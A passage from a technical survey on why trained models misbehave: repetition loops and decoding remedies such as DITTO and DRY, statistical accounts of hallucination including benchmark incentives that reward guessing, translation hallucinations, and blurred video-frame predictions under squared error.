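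Even at a higher temperature, a model's errors can waste steps. Pipis and colleagues added exploration to the training walks, so that at the root they took the correct path half of the time and a wrong one a fifth of the time. At a temperature of 1, the trained model needed 67.4 steps on average and a perfect model 24.6. The trained model reached the goal within the token limit in 72% of cases, a perfect model almost always. A model that only guessed which path to take at the root would need about 87 steps without the token limit, so the trained model had probably learnt little about that choice. In the second experiment, where the errors were small, the trained model needed 29.6 steps and a perfect model 29.9. A higher temperature is a good remedy only when the errors are small. OpenThinker3 seems to have some large errors, because at high temperatures it stops looping but still writes much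 longer solutions than its teacher.

### How a loop locks in

In real models, the probability of the easy step rises the more often the model has taken it, whereas in the proposition it stays the same. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this rise by giving a 750-million-parameter transformer contexts that repeated one sentence up to a hundred times. They used thousands of sentences from Wikipedia and books, as well as strings of random words. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than at their first appearance. The probabilities kept rising almost steadily with each copy until they levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, but the probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding and beam search produce such sentences, which helps to explain why they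 are the methods most prone to loops.

People rarely repeat a sentence immediately, and only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103, the Wikipedia articles used to train the model, repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model has learnt a shortcut, which is to find an earlier passage that matches the recent words and copy the word that came next. This is usually a good guess because names and set phrases recur often. The paper does not identify what in the network produces this shortcut.

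A very small amount of repetitive data may be enough to make a model repeat itself. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only goes back and forth between start and root. The trained model's probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas it stayed roughly constant in a model trained without these walks. A perfect model of the same data would show the same rise. An ordinary walk makes one lap from start to root and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a looping walk makes it with certainty, so every lap multiplies the odds in favour of a looping walk by almost five. By Bayes' rule, the probability of another jump back is 30% on the first visit to the root, 39% after three laps, 84% after five and 99.8% after eight. Web pages that repeat one line hundreds of times could have the same effect on a language model. Lock-in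 alone therefore doesn't prove a learning error, because after eight copies of a sentence the training data may really continue with a ninth.

Whether a loop ends also depends on the decoding rule. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that as long as a model stays in a loop, its context is completely determined. The probability of another full copy is then the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the repeated sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.92, plain sampling produces another copy with a probability of 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, and ten more copies with a probability of 0.02%. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the repeated token at each step, so the loop never ends.

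Chen and Wang gave eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters sentences and other short texts repeated up to 200 times. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, stayed locked in repetition through the last ten copies measured. Under plain sampling, none did. But even when escape from a loop is possible, it may be too unlikely to matter. They asked Qwen3-4B 360 times for structured output such as tables or lists. Its recommended settings, a temperature of 0.6 with truncation, produced 59 loops that ran to the limit of 3,000 tokens. Without truncation, the same temperature still produced 53, and a temperature of 1 produced 24. Truncation removes senseless tokens but can also remove the tokens that would end a loop, though in this test the low temperature contributed more to the looping.

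### Objective, data, language or network

Researchers have proposed at least four causes of repetition loops. Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective. They argue that it does little to ensure that the right token ranks first, and that it never trains a model on its own output. Their best evidence is that further training against repetition cut repeated four-word runs under greedy decoding from 44% to 14%, while perplexity barely changed, from 25.6 to 25.4. This shows that models with nearly equal loss can repeat themselves to very different degrees, but it does not show that the objective causes the repetition.

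They also report that the model's most probable next word had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for human text. This compares the mode of the model's distribution with samples from the human one. Suppose that at every position a word that had already appeared had a probability of 0.6, and many new words shared the rest. People would repeat a word 60% of the time, but a perfect model's most probable word would be a repeat every time. A fairer test is to sample from the model. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a likelihood-trained model using nucleus sampling at 0.9 repeated 1.4% of its four-word sequences, close to the 1.1% in human text. The same model repeated 44% with greedy decoding, so most of its excess repetition came from the decoding rule.

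A second explanation is that models repeat because their training data is repetitive. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) divided five datasets by how repetitive the texts were and trained GPT-2 on each part. The more repetitive the training text, the more repetitive the output. Reducing the model's attention to repeated words during training made the output less repetitive. They argue that training methods that penalize repetition work because they weaken the influence of repeated words in the data, even if the methods were designed with a different rationale. Because these experiments changed the data or the training, they are stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of finished models, though they all used one kind of model.

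Reasoning models fit this account too. The instruction-following versions of Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math rarely loop, while versions trained on long chains of thought, which contain a lot of restating and backtracking, loop often. But this training data would also make the easy step of the proposition more common, so either the data or a learning error could explain the looping.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attribute repetition to language itself. They approximate a text generator by a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one, and define a word's inflow as the sum of the probabilities of reaching it from every word in the vocabulary. Since each word's outgoing probabilities add up to 1, the average inflow is exactly 1. A word with an inflow of 50 can be reached from many words, so the generator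 keeps returning to it. They lower the inflow by merging such a word with the word before it into one vocabulary entry. Li and colleagues later found that merging only the pairs that are repetitive in the training data works as well as merging all of them, while merging a random selection of the same size does not help. This suggests that the repetition comes from the training data. Xu and colleagues add that a model that considers only the current word cannot explain why the chance of a repeat grows with the number of earlier copies.

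The last possible cause is the trained network, in particular its "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier match for the recent text and copy what followed it. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared 17 independently trained models. Starting from each of 96 random pairs of tokens, each model repeatedly generated its most probable next token, given only the last two tokens. The score is the share of starting pairs that led to one token repeating forever.

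Four of the models are similar in size, with 125 to 169 million parameters, and were trained on the same corpus, the Pile. Pythia scored 0.43, GPT-Neo 0.05, and RWKV and Mamba 0. The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo persisted at larger sizes. Most of these larger models ended up at the newline token equally often, but a newline leads to another newline in Pythia and not in GPT-Neo. The corpus and the number of parameters therefore do not determine this property. Whether a model is a transformer does not explain it alone either, since Pythia and GPT-Neo both are. The cause could be the optimiser, the order of the data or the way the tokenizer splits text.

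The census cannot overturn the experiments of Li and colleagues, because it only observes finished models and does not vary their training. It also does not directly measure ordinary generated text. When Vera Zúñiga gave six models the last 16 tokens as context instead of two, the score fell to zero in four of them, and nine tokens of prompt were enough to change a model's result completely. Pythia scored 0.46, and a version trained on the Pile without near-duplicates scored 0.43. These similar scores are weak evidence against the data account, because the smaller corpus ran out before training ended and the second model was trained on much of it twice, which reintroduced repetition. The census does weaken the explanation by inflow, because the tokens at which the models got stuck had unusually high inflow, compared with words of similar frequency, in only one of 13 models.

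### Unlikelihood training and DITTO

The first training methods against loops date from a time when greedy decoding and beam search were still common for open-ended text. Welleck and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss at each position:

$$-\log q_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;-\;\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-q_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The set *C<sub>t</sub>* contains all earlier tokens of the text except the correct next one. With α = 1, the "unlikelihood" term adds 2.3 nats to the loss for a wrong repeat with a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 nats for one with a probability of 0.01. It also penalises common words like "the" whenever they could come next but do not, and perplexity rose from 25.6 to 26.9.

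That version still trains only on human text, where loops hardly occur. In a second version, the model continues a 50-word opening for 100 words with greedy decoding, and the penalty applies to words in a repeated run. This took 1,500 updates, half of them with the ordinary loss. When a model trained with both versions used beam search, 1.3% of its four-word runs were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Crowdworkers preferred its output to beam search from the original model in 82% of comparisons. They preferred it to nucleus sampling from the original model in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant, though a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

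When Xu and colleagues tested these models on repeated sentences, the probability of each further copy still rose. Unlikelihood training had made loops less likely to start but had not removed the lock-in. Their own method, DITTO, goes after the lock-in itself. It takes a sentence from the corpus, repeats it until the context is full, and trains the model on this artificial text with the loss

$$-\log\Big(1-\big|\,q_\theta(x_{n,l})-\lambda\,q^{*}(x_{n-1,l})\,\big|\Big)$$

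Here *x<sub>n,l</sub>* is token *l* of copy *n*, and *q*\* is the model's probability for the same token one copy earlier, which is treated as a constant during training. The loss is zero when each token's probability is λ times its probability in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a token that starts at 0.8 should fall to 0.4, then 0.2. Every second update uses the ordinary loss on real text, so that the model can still repeat names. After 10,000 updates, the probability of another copy fell quickly with each repetition.

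Xu and colleagues compared the methods on openings from Wikipedia articles. Mauve, the closeness of generated to human text, runs from 0 to 1 here:

| Training and decoding | Repeated four-word runs | Mauve | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, greedy | 44.2% | 0.34 | 25.7 |
| Unlikelihood on human text, greedy | 28.3% | 0.57 | 27.0 |
| Unlikelihood, both versions, greedy | 7.6% | 0.48 | 26.0 |
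| DITTO, greedy | 22.0% | 0.77 | 24.3 |
| Likelihood, nucleus sampling at 0.9 | 1.4% | 0.94 | 25.7 |
| Human text | 1.1% | | |

Under greedy decoding, the model with the fewest repeats did not produce the most human-like text. Xu and colleagues say it often drifted from the opening. DITTO produced the most human-like text of the greedy methods, but a fifth of its four-word sequences were still repeats. Nucleus sampling from the unchanged model produced fewer repeats and more human-like text than any of the greedy methods, which may be why changing the decoding settings became the usual remedy.

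### Penalties at sampling time

Most software for running language models can lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the raw score of every such token, and a frequency penalty subtracts more for each appearance. Subtracting *d* divides a token's odds by e<sup>*d*</sup> if the competing tokens are not penalised. A penalty of 2 therefore lowers a loop token's probability from 0.999 to 0.993, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 still allows no other token. A penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.87, so nucleus sampling allows at least one alternative. In ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang studied, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the repeated texts locked in repetition. A frequency penalty over the whole context, which grows with every copy, left none locked.

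Such penalties also hit words that have every reason to recur. A more selective method, DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), penalises a token only if it would extend an exact copy of earlier text. If the last *M* tokens match an earlier passage, the token that followed there loses

$$0.8\times 1.75^{\,M-2}$$

from its score, with the usual settings and *M* of at least 2. That is 1.4 after three matching tokens and 70 after ten. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, compared the common methods on 16,566 outputs from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They counted the share of tokens that extended a copy at least four tokens long:

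| Method | Tokens extending a copy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeated runs | 4.3% |

The outright ban removed the most repetition, but it lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than ten points on both GSM8K and MMLU. Weidmann and colleagues report no such loss for DRY, but Chen and Wang found that it lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions and the penalty begins after only a few matching tokens. Chen and Wang used smaller models, which may be more sensitive, and nobody has yet run both sets of tests under the same conditions. Weidmann invented DRY, so Chen and Wang's independent result deserves some extra weight.

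DRY also cannot increase its penalty in a loop made of short lines or database records, because it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to protect formatting. Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every few tokens of repeated text. With six tokens between colons, 61% of the texts that had been stuck in a loop under nucleus sampling stayed stuck under DRY, and with eight tokens only 0.2% did. They therefore propose a penalty that triples each time the same continuation recurs, regardless of line breaks. Of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 looped until they reached the length limit under the developers' recommended settings, and 150 did with DRY. When the new penalty replaced DRY's own rule, only one did, and accuracy in mathematics returned to its normal level.

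All of these rules apply whether or not the user wants repetition. When asked to repeat a text word for word, models did so more than 90% of the time without a penalty and about 10% of the time with DRY. On a stricter copying test, the new penalty alone recovered only about half of the loss caused by DRY.

### Changing the training instead

Penalties do not change the model's probabilities, so they cannot supply the progress step that the model never learnt. Pipis and colleagues removed one kind of loop in the star graph by changing the data. In the version with small errors, they lowered each tried path's probability by 0.1 and shared the difference among the untried paths. Greedy decoding then reached the goal every time and never tried a path twice. Teachers' solutions could similarly favour a new approach after a failed one. For hard steps, Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints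 to the teacher's text where the student's loss is high, but they have not tested this.

There is less evidence from full-sized models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which Chen and Wang cite, fine-tunes models that were compressed by removing some of their parameters, with separate objectives that target entering a loop and staying in it. Reinforcement learning has not reliably stopped looping so far. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its responses to the contest problems under greedy decoding, and a version given a small amount of reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

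## Why likelihood-trained language models state falsehoods

A language model can avoid loops and nonsense and still write fluent, plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues argue that likelihood training leads to such errors even if the training text contains no false statements. A model that predicts new text well must give some probability to facts absent from its training text, and it often cannot separate them from falsehoods.

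### From generating statements to classifying them

The argument compares generating true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but false ones, of sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. The data distribution *p* gives *E* zero probability. The error rate, err, is the probability that a sample from the model *q* is in *E*.

Any such model can also act as a classifier. It labels a statement valid if *q* gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and false otherwise. In the test for this classifier, half of the statements come from *p* and half are random picks from *E*. If err<sub>class</sub> is the share that it labels wrongly, then

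$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\lvert q(A)-p(A)\rvert$$

Here *A* is the set of statements above the threshold, and δ is the difference between the set's probability under the model and its probability in the data.

The proof treats statements above the threshold separately from the set *B* of statements below it. A false statement above the threshold appears in the test with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model generates it with probability more than 1/|*E*|, more than twice as often. In *B*, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements, which appear in the test at half their probability in the data. Twice this part of the misclassification rate is therefore *p*(*B*), the probability of *B* in the data. The model generates statements in *B* with probability at least *p*(*B*) − δ. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|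 of this, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each has probability at most 1/|*E*|. The rest is the probability of generating a falsehood in *B*, and adding the probability of generating one above the threshold gives the bound.

### Why cross-entropy training keeps δ small

Suppose one multiplies the model's probability for every statement in *A* by a factor *s* and rescales the results to sum to one. The cross-entropy changes by

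$$-p(A)\ln s+\ln\big[1-q(A)+s\,q(A)\big]$$

The slope of this expression at *s* = 1 is *q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in *s* lowers the loss. Training should therefore bring δ close to zero in any model flexible enough to make this one adjustment. A small δ is a very weak form of calibration, since even a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

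A small world with 1,000 people shows how this leads to errors. Each person has one birthday, so there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, and writers mention everyone equally often. Three models have all learnt the birthdays of the same 800 people and know nothing about the other 200:

| What the model does about the 200 | Forward KL (nats) | δ | Lower bound on false statements | Actual false statements |
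|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads a probability of 20% over all their possible birthdays | 1.18 | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Spreads a probability of 1% over them | 1.61 | 0.19 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Picks one date for each person and gives the picks 20% | infinite | 0.20 | none | 19.9% |

The second model produces a twentieth as many falsehoods as the first, but its loss on fresh text is 0.43 nats per statement higher. The first model therefore has a higher likelihood, even though both encode the same facts. The third model shows that miscalibration does not by itself reduce errors.

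This argument concerns loss on text the model has not seen. A model that only copied its corpus would state no falsehoods if the corpus had none, and neither would a model that always answered "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions. Neither model predicts new text well, so the bound concerns models that achieve low loss on held-out data, which is what developers measure.

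### Birthdays that appear only once

Nobody can directly count the real facts that a corpus leaves out, but an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses only the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains a million statements of birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If we remove a statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining corpus doesn't give that person's birthday. A new statement is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it is about someone whose birthday the corpus lacks is also about 20%.

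A model has no basis for guessing these people's birthdays. If it gives a date as often as the data do, it is right about them one time in 365, and its overall error rate is at least 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%. This is why, as a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors need not be about the people mentioned once, because the model may have memorised their birthdays. The number of people mentioned once is used only to estimate how many others are missing from the data.

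The full theorem has correction terms. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *s*₁ the share of them whose question receives a substantive answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;s_1-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of false answers to question *c*, here 364 dates. With *s*₁ at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples but 18.0% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do almost as well as the bound allows, by memorising the birthdays in the corpus and guessing the others at random.

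The link to facts seen once comes from Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They assumed that the model generates text without a prompt, that each document contains at most one fact, and that the model is calibrated at every level of probability. Their examples included reports of what someone ate for lunch, where, and why. If half of such reports appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it generates. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, requires calibration only at a single threshold, and connects many other kinds of error to classification.

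### Facts that the bound does not cover

The argument about facts seen once barely applies to facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday, which large models rarely get wrong. Titles of articles and books also usually appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models have still invented many, and in one case lawyers were fined for citing court decisions that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors may occur because the network has too little capacity to store every title.

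This argument also does not apply to arithmetic and other systematic facts, because a model can learn the rule behind them. A model that cannot represent the rule may still fail, and the general inequality covers this case because such a model is also a poor classifier. For example, "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same phrase with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model cannot choose correctly between the endings because it predicts each word from only the previous two, which are the same in both sentences. Kalai and colleagues prove that it errs at least half of the time, however much text it is trained on, if the two openings are equally common and these are the only possible endings. The error comes from the model's restrictions, and a better model removes it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three,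 while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

Finally, a model can abstain more often than its training data do. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, but its δ is large because it gives abstentions much more probability than they have in the data. People seldom begin a statement and then admit they do not know how it ends, so training on their text does little to make a model do this.

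### Calibration is not the only route to errors

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, a developer might hope that dropping it would help. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show when it does not. They call the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data its innovation rate. A model can hallucinate only if this rate is above zero, since the theory assumes that the training data are true. Conversely, they prove that a model which innovates almost certainly hallucinates, with a probability of at least

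$$1-\frac{K}{|U|}$$

where *U* is the set of unseen statements and *K* is the largest possible number of facts. The proof needs no calibration. It assumes that facts are rare and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava therefore describe innovation as an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

They also bound how much of this probability goes to falsehoods. If *K*/|*U*| is 1/365, one can be 90% confident that falsehoods receive at least 97% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements. The second model in the table above does better than the first because it gives unseen statements one-twentieth as much probability, though almost all of that still goes to falsehoods. More training data would help only if the model then gave less probability to unseen statements.

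On this account, models state falsehoods because their data lacks some information and they go beyond the data anyway. Likelihood matters only because it encourages them to go beyond the data. But the theorem's assumption about unseen statements excludes anything with a learnable pattern. For example, a model that has learnt to add can state millions of correct sums that appear nowhere in its corpus. The theorem therefore applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays and does not show that generalising leads to falsehoods in general.

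Das and Srivastava trained *n*-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. Human judges and four language models assessed whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed rose closely with the share of texts not found in the training data. This supports a link between novelty and bad output in very simple models, but it was not a test of factual accuracy, since a text that could pass for a review may still make false claims about a product.

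### Falsehoods as a result of limited memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that guessing about unseen facts cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, allowing models to abstain should solve the problem, but models that are allowed to abstain still state falsehoods confidently and also refuse questions they could answer. Guo and Li therefore study a model that has seen every fact and only has to remember which statements are true. It gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1, and its memory is too small to store the facts exactly.

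They prove that in the limit where facts are very rare among plausible statements, the minimum memory per fact is a KL divergence, from the distribution of confidences on facts to the distribution on false statements. If the score is the logarithmic loss, the best use of limited memory is unique. The model gives all facts the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero, but a fraction *f* of them get exactly the same confidence as the facts, where

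$$\text{bits of memory per fact}=\log_2\frac1f$$

A model with too little memory for its facts makes the same kind of error as a doorman whose guest list has only initials. He admits every guest, but also any stranger with matching initials. Suppose a model has to remember 10,000 identity numbers of 13 digits each and has 10 bits of memory per number. It then accepts one in 1,024 false numbers, which is almost a million false numbers for every real one. Each extra bit of memory per number halves the fraction of false numbers it accepts. Raising the model's confidence threshold does not help, because any threshold that removes these falsehoods also removes all the facts.

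Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As the theory predicts, the networks gave some false strings confidences as high as those of the real ones. For a given level of error, they stored only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. The networks did not match the predicted distributions exactly, and their confidences spread out when training gave little weight to facts. In further tests with 10,000 synthetic identity numbers or real book numbers, the pretrained language model Qwen3.5-2B stored 14% to 22% more information than the minimum. In all of these tests, the models judged given statements rather than producing answers, so the results do not directly predict how often a chatbot states a falsehood.

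This theory attributes falsehoods to limited capacity. The logarithmic loss determines the form of the errors, but Guo and Li show that any yes-or-no rule faces a trade-off between accepting falsehoods, rejecting facts and using more memory. The theory may explain the invented article titles that the argument about missing facts does not. It is also compatible with the 2025 inequality, in which a model with too little capacity has a high misclassification rate. It adds an estimate of how many errors a model makes with a given amount of memory, and an explanation of why the model is confident in them.

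A model with billions of parameters may still lack enough memory for a particular set of facts, because grammar, reasoning and other kinds of knowledge take up parameters too and reduce the training loss more. In the tests, Qwen3.5-2B fine-tuned with LoRA stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 bits in the small networks that Guo and Li trained from scratch.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

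Several publications have concluded from arguments of this kind that language models will always hallucinate. The 2025 paper limits this claim to base models, which have had only pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, replies that models can abstain when they are uncertain. This does not fully answer Guo and Li, because a model with too little memory may be as confident about some falsehoods as about facts, and its confidence would then not show when to abstain.

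Language models can differ widely in how often they abstain when asked about invented names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified 200 made-up microbial species and were explicitly allowed to answer "NA". A third of all responses assigned a category anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GPT-5 at 2.5%. The best models almost eliminated this type of hallucination, but a model that always abstained would have had a perfect score, and the test did not measure how often the models would decline to classify a real species.

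Another objection is that hallucinations come from producing one word at a time. After writing "Adam Kalai was born on", a model has to continue with a date, whether or not it has learned the right one. Kalai and colleagues reply that, because the chain rule is exact, a model that generated whole sentences at once would face the same bound. This is correct statistically, but word-by-word generation could still cause additional errors in real networks, which may be unable to compute in advance whether they can finish a sentence truthfully.

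### Translations that ignore the source

In translation, the source text already contains the relevant information. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for translation models to hallucinate, since one could check each output against the source and discard the bad ones. Translation models nevertheless produce fluent sentences unrelated to their input. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, connected this failure to exposure bias, the mismatch between training, where a model predicts each word from the correct preceding text, and use, where it predicts from its own previous output.

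Researchers trained German-to-English models on medical texts and tested them on other medical texts and on four unfamiliar kinds of text: computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Human judges counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. For example, one model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." A verse about not listening to those who deny the truth was translated as a warning not to drive or use machines, like those in medicine leaflets.

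The change of subject had by far the largest effect. Likelihood-trained models hallucinated in 1% to 2% of medical translations and in 33% to 35% of the others. Wang and Sennrich then trained the models further with minimum risk training, which scores translations that the model itself has generated. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations on unfamiliar texts for models trained with label smoothing, a technique that discourages extreme probabilities:

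| Beam width | Likelihood training | With minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

To find out why, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the likelihood-trained model gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were similar, because the model relied more on the preceding English words than on the German source. A translation that began wrongly therefore incurred almost no further penalty, and a wide beam was more likely to keep it until it was chosen as the output. Minimum risk training gave the correct translation a larger advantage in probability at later words.

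These experiments are good evidence that training on a model's own output can reduce hallucinations, but weaker evidence that exposure bias is the reason. Minimum risk training also replaces the likelihood objective with a score for the whole translation, and either change could make the model rely more on the source. About four fifths of the hallucinations at a beam width of 4 remained after minimum risk training, and Wang and Sennrich call exposure bias only partly to blame. The results also partly separate the causes, since the choice of test texts changed the hallucination rate by more than 30 percentage points, the beam width by 12 and the training method by 3 to 7.

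### Why falsehoods survive later training

Training language models after pretraining to be helpful and accurate can reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests undermine this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it abstains.

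Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, the first abstains and the second guesses, getting a tenth of them right. The second model scores 64% to the first's 60%, although it has given 360 false answers and the first has given none. A developer who chooses models by accuracy will choose the second. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10. A fair answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6, while an abstention may get only 3 or 4 because it does not help the user.

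They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence target *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and an abstention scores zero. A model whose answer is right with probability *c* then has an expected score of

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, each wrong answer costs 3 points, so the honest model in the example would score 600 and the guesser −440. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, because an additional test for hallucinations would have little influence as long as the main rankings reward guessing. They repeat the case against accuracy-based grading in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

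The mathematical argument that accuracy-based grading rewards guessing is simple and hard to dispute, but its practical importance is less certain. The 2025 paper does not compare hallucination rates between models trained under different grading rules. Benchmarks also affect models only to the extent that developers train or select for high scores on them. Several studies cited in the paper found that access to a search engine or document collection reduces hallucinations, and such access would also ease the memory limits that Guo and Li describe. However, accuracy-based grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

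Two plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report show how later training can affect calibration. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options are correct. The two agreed well before reinforcement learning, as one would expect after training on cross-entropy, but less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory that a model must become less calibrated to hallucinate less about arbitrary facts.

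The plots cannot show whether GPT-4 made that exchange. In the birthday example, the cautious model and the overconfident guesser are both poorly calibrated, but only the cautious one states fewer falsehoods. The plots also concern a choice between given answers, whereas the theory concerns statements that a model produces itself. Measuring a model's stated confidence directly would not show this either because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has no calibration error.

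## Why squared-error training blurs predicted frames

The earlier frames of a video usually don't determine exactly what comes next. If a network is trained to predict the next frame by minimizing squared error, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of all the frames that could follow. The average of several sharp frames is usually blurred, and it may not resemble any frame in the data.

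### The average of two sharp frames

Let *y* be the brightness of one pixel in the next frame, *x* the frames so far and *f* the prediction. Write *m* for the conditional mean, the average of *y* given *x*. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\mid x\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m)^2\mid x\big]+(m-f)^2$$

The cross term, 2(*m* − *f*) times the average of *y* − *m*, is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The expected squared error is therefore the pixel's variance, which no prediction can change, plus (*m* − *f*)², which is smallest when *f* equals *m*. A frame's squared error is the sum of its pixels' squared errors, so the frame that minimizes the expected error is the pixel-by-pixel average of the possible frames, weighted by their probabilities.

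Suppose a white object (brightness 1) will appear on a black background (brightness 0), either on the left or on the right, with equal chance. The table gives the squared error per affected pixel:

| Prediction | Object appears left | Object appears right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (0.5) in both places | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| White object on the left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No object | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

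The grey frame has the lowest loss, although no real frame contains two grey objects. The sharp guess does no better than an empty frame, because a misplaced object causes errors both where it is drawn and where it should be.

The advantage of a blurred prediction over a sharp one depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If the object appears on the left with probability *p*, at least one half, and otherwise on the right, the best prediction has brightness *p* on the left and 1 − *p* on the right. Its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) per pixel, compared with 1 − *p* for a sharp guess. At 99% certainty, these errors are 0.0099 and 0.0100, and the best frame is almost sharp. A well-trained network therefore blurs a moving arm whose position is uncertain but keeps the wall behind it sharp.

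A model trained with absolute error learns to predict each pixel's median instead of its mean. If the object has a 60% chance of appearing on the left, the median frame shows a sharp object there. But if the object is equally likely to appear in any of three places, each place is empty two times out of three, so the median frame shows no object.

Blur grows when a model takes its own predictions as input. Suppose the object moves one place to the left or right at random in every frame. The best first prediction has brightness 0.5 in two places. A network that treats a grey object as half a white one then predicts 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for the second frame, and by the tenth frame the brightest place has a brightness of about 0.25. This fading is correct under squared error because each prediction is the average of the possible futures. A real network may do worse, because its single-step training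 included no half-transparent objects.

### Gradient-difference and adversarial losses

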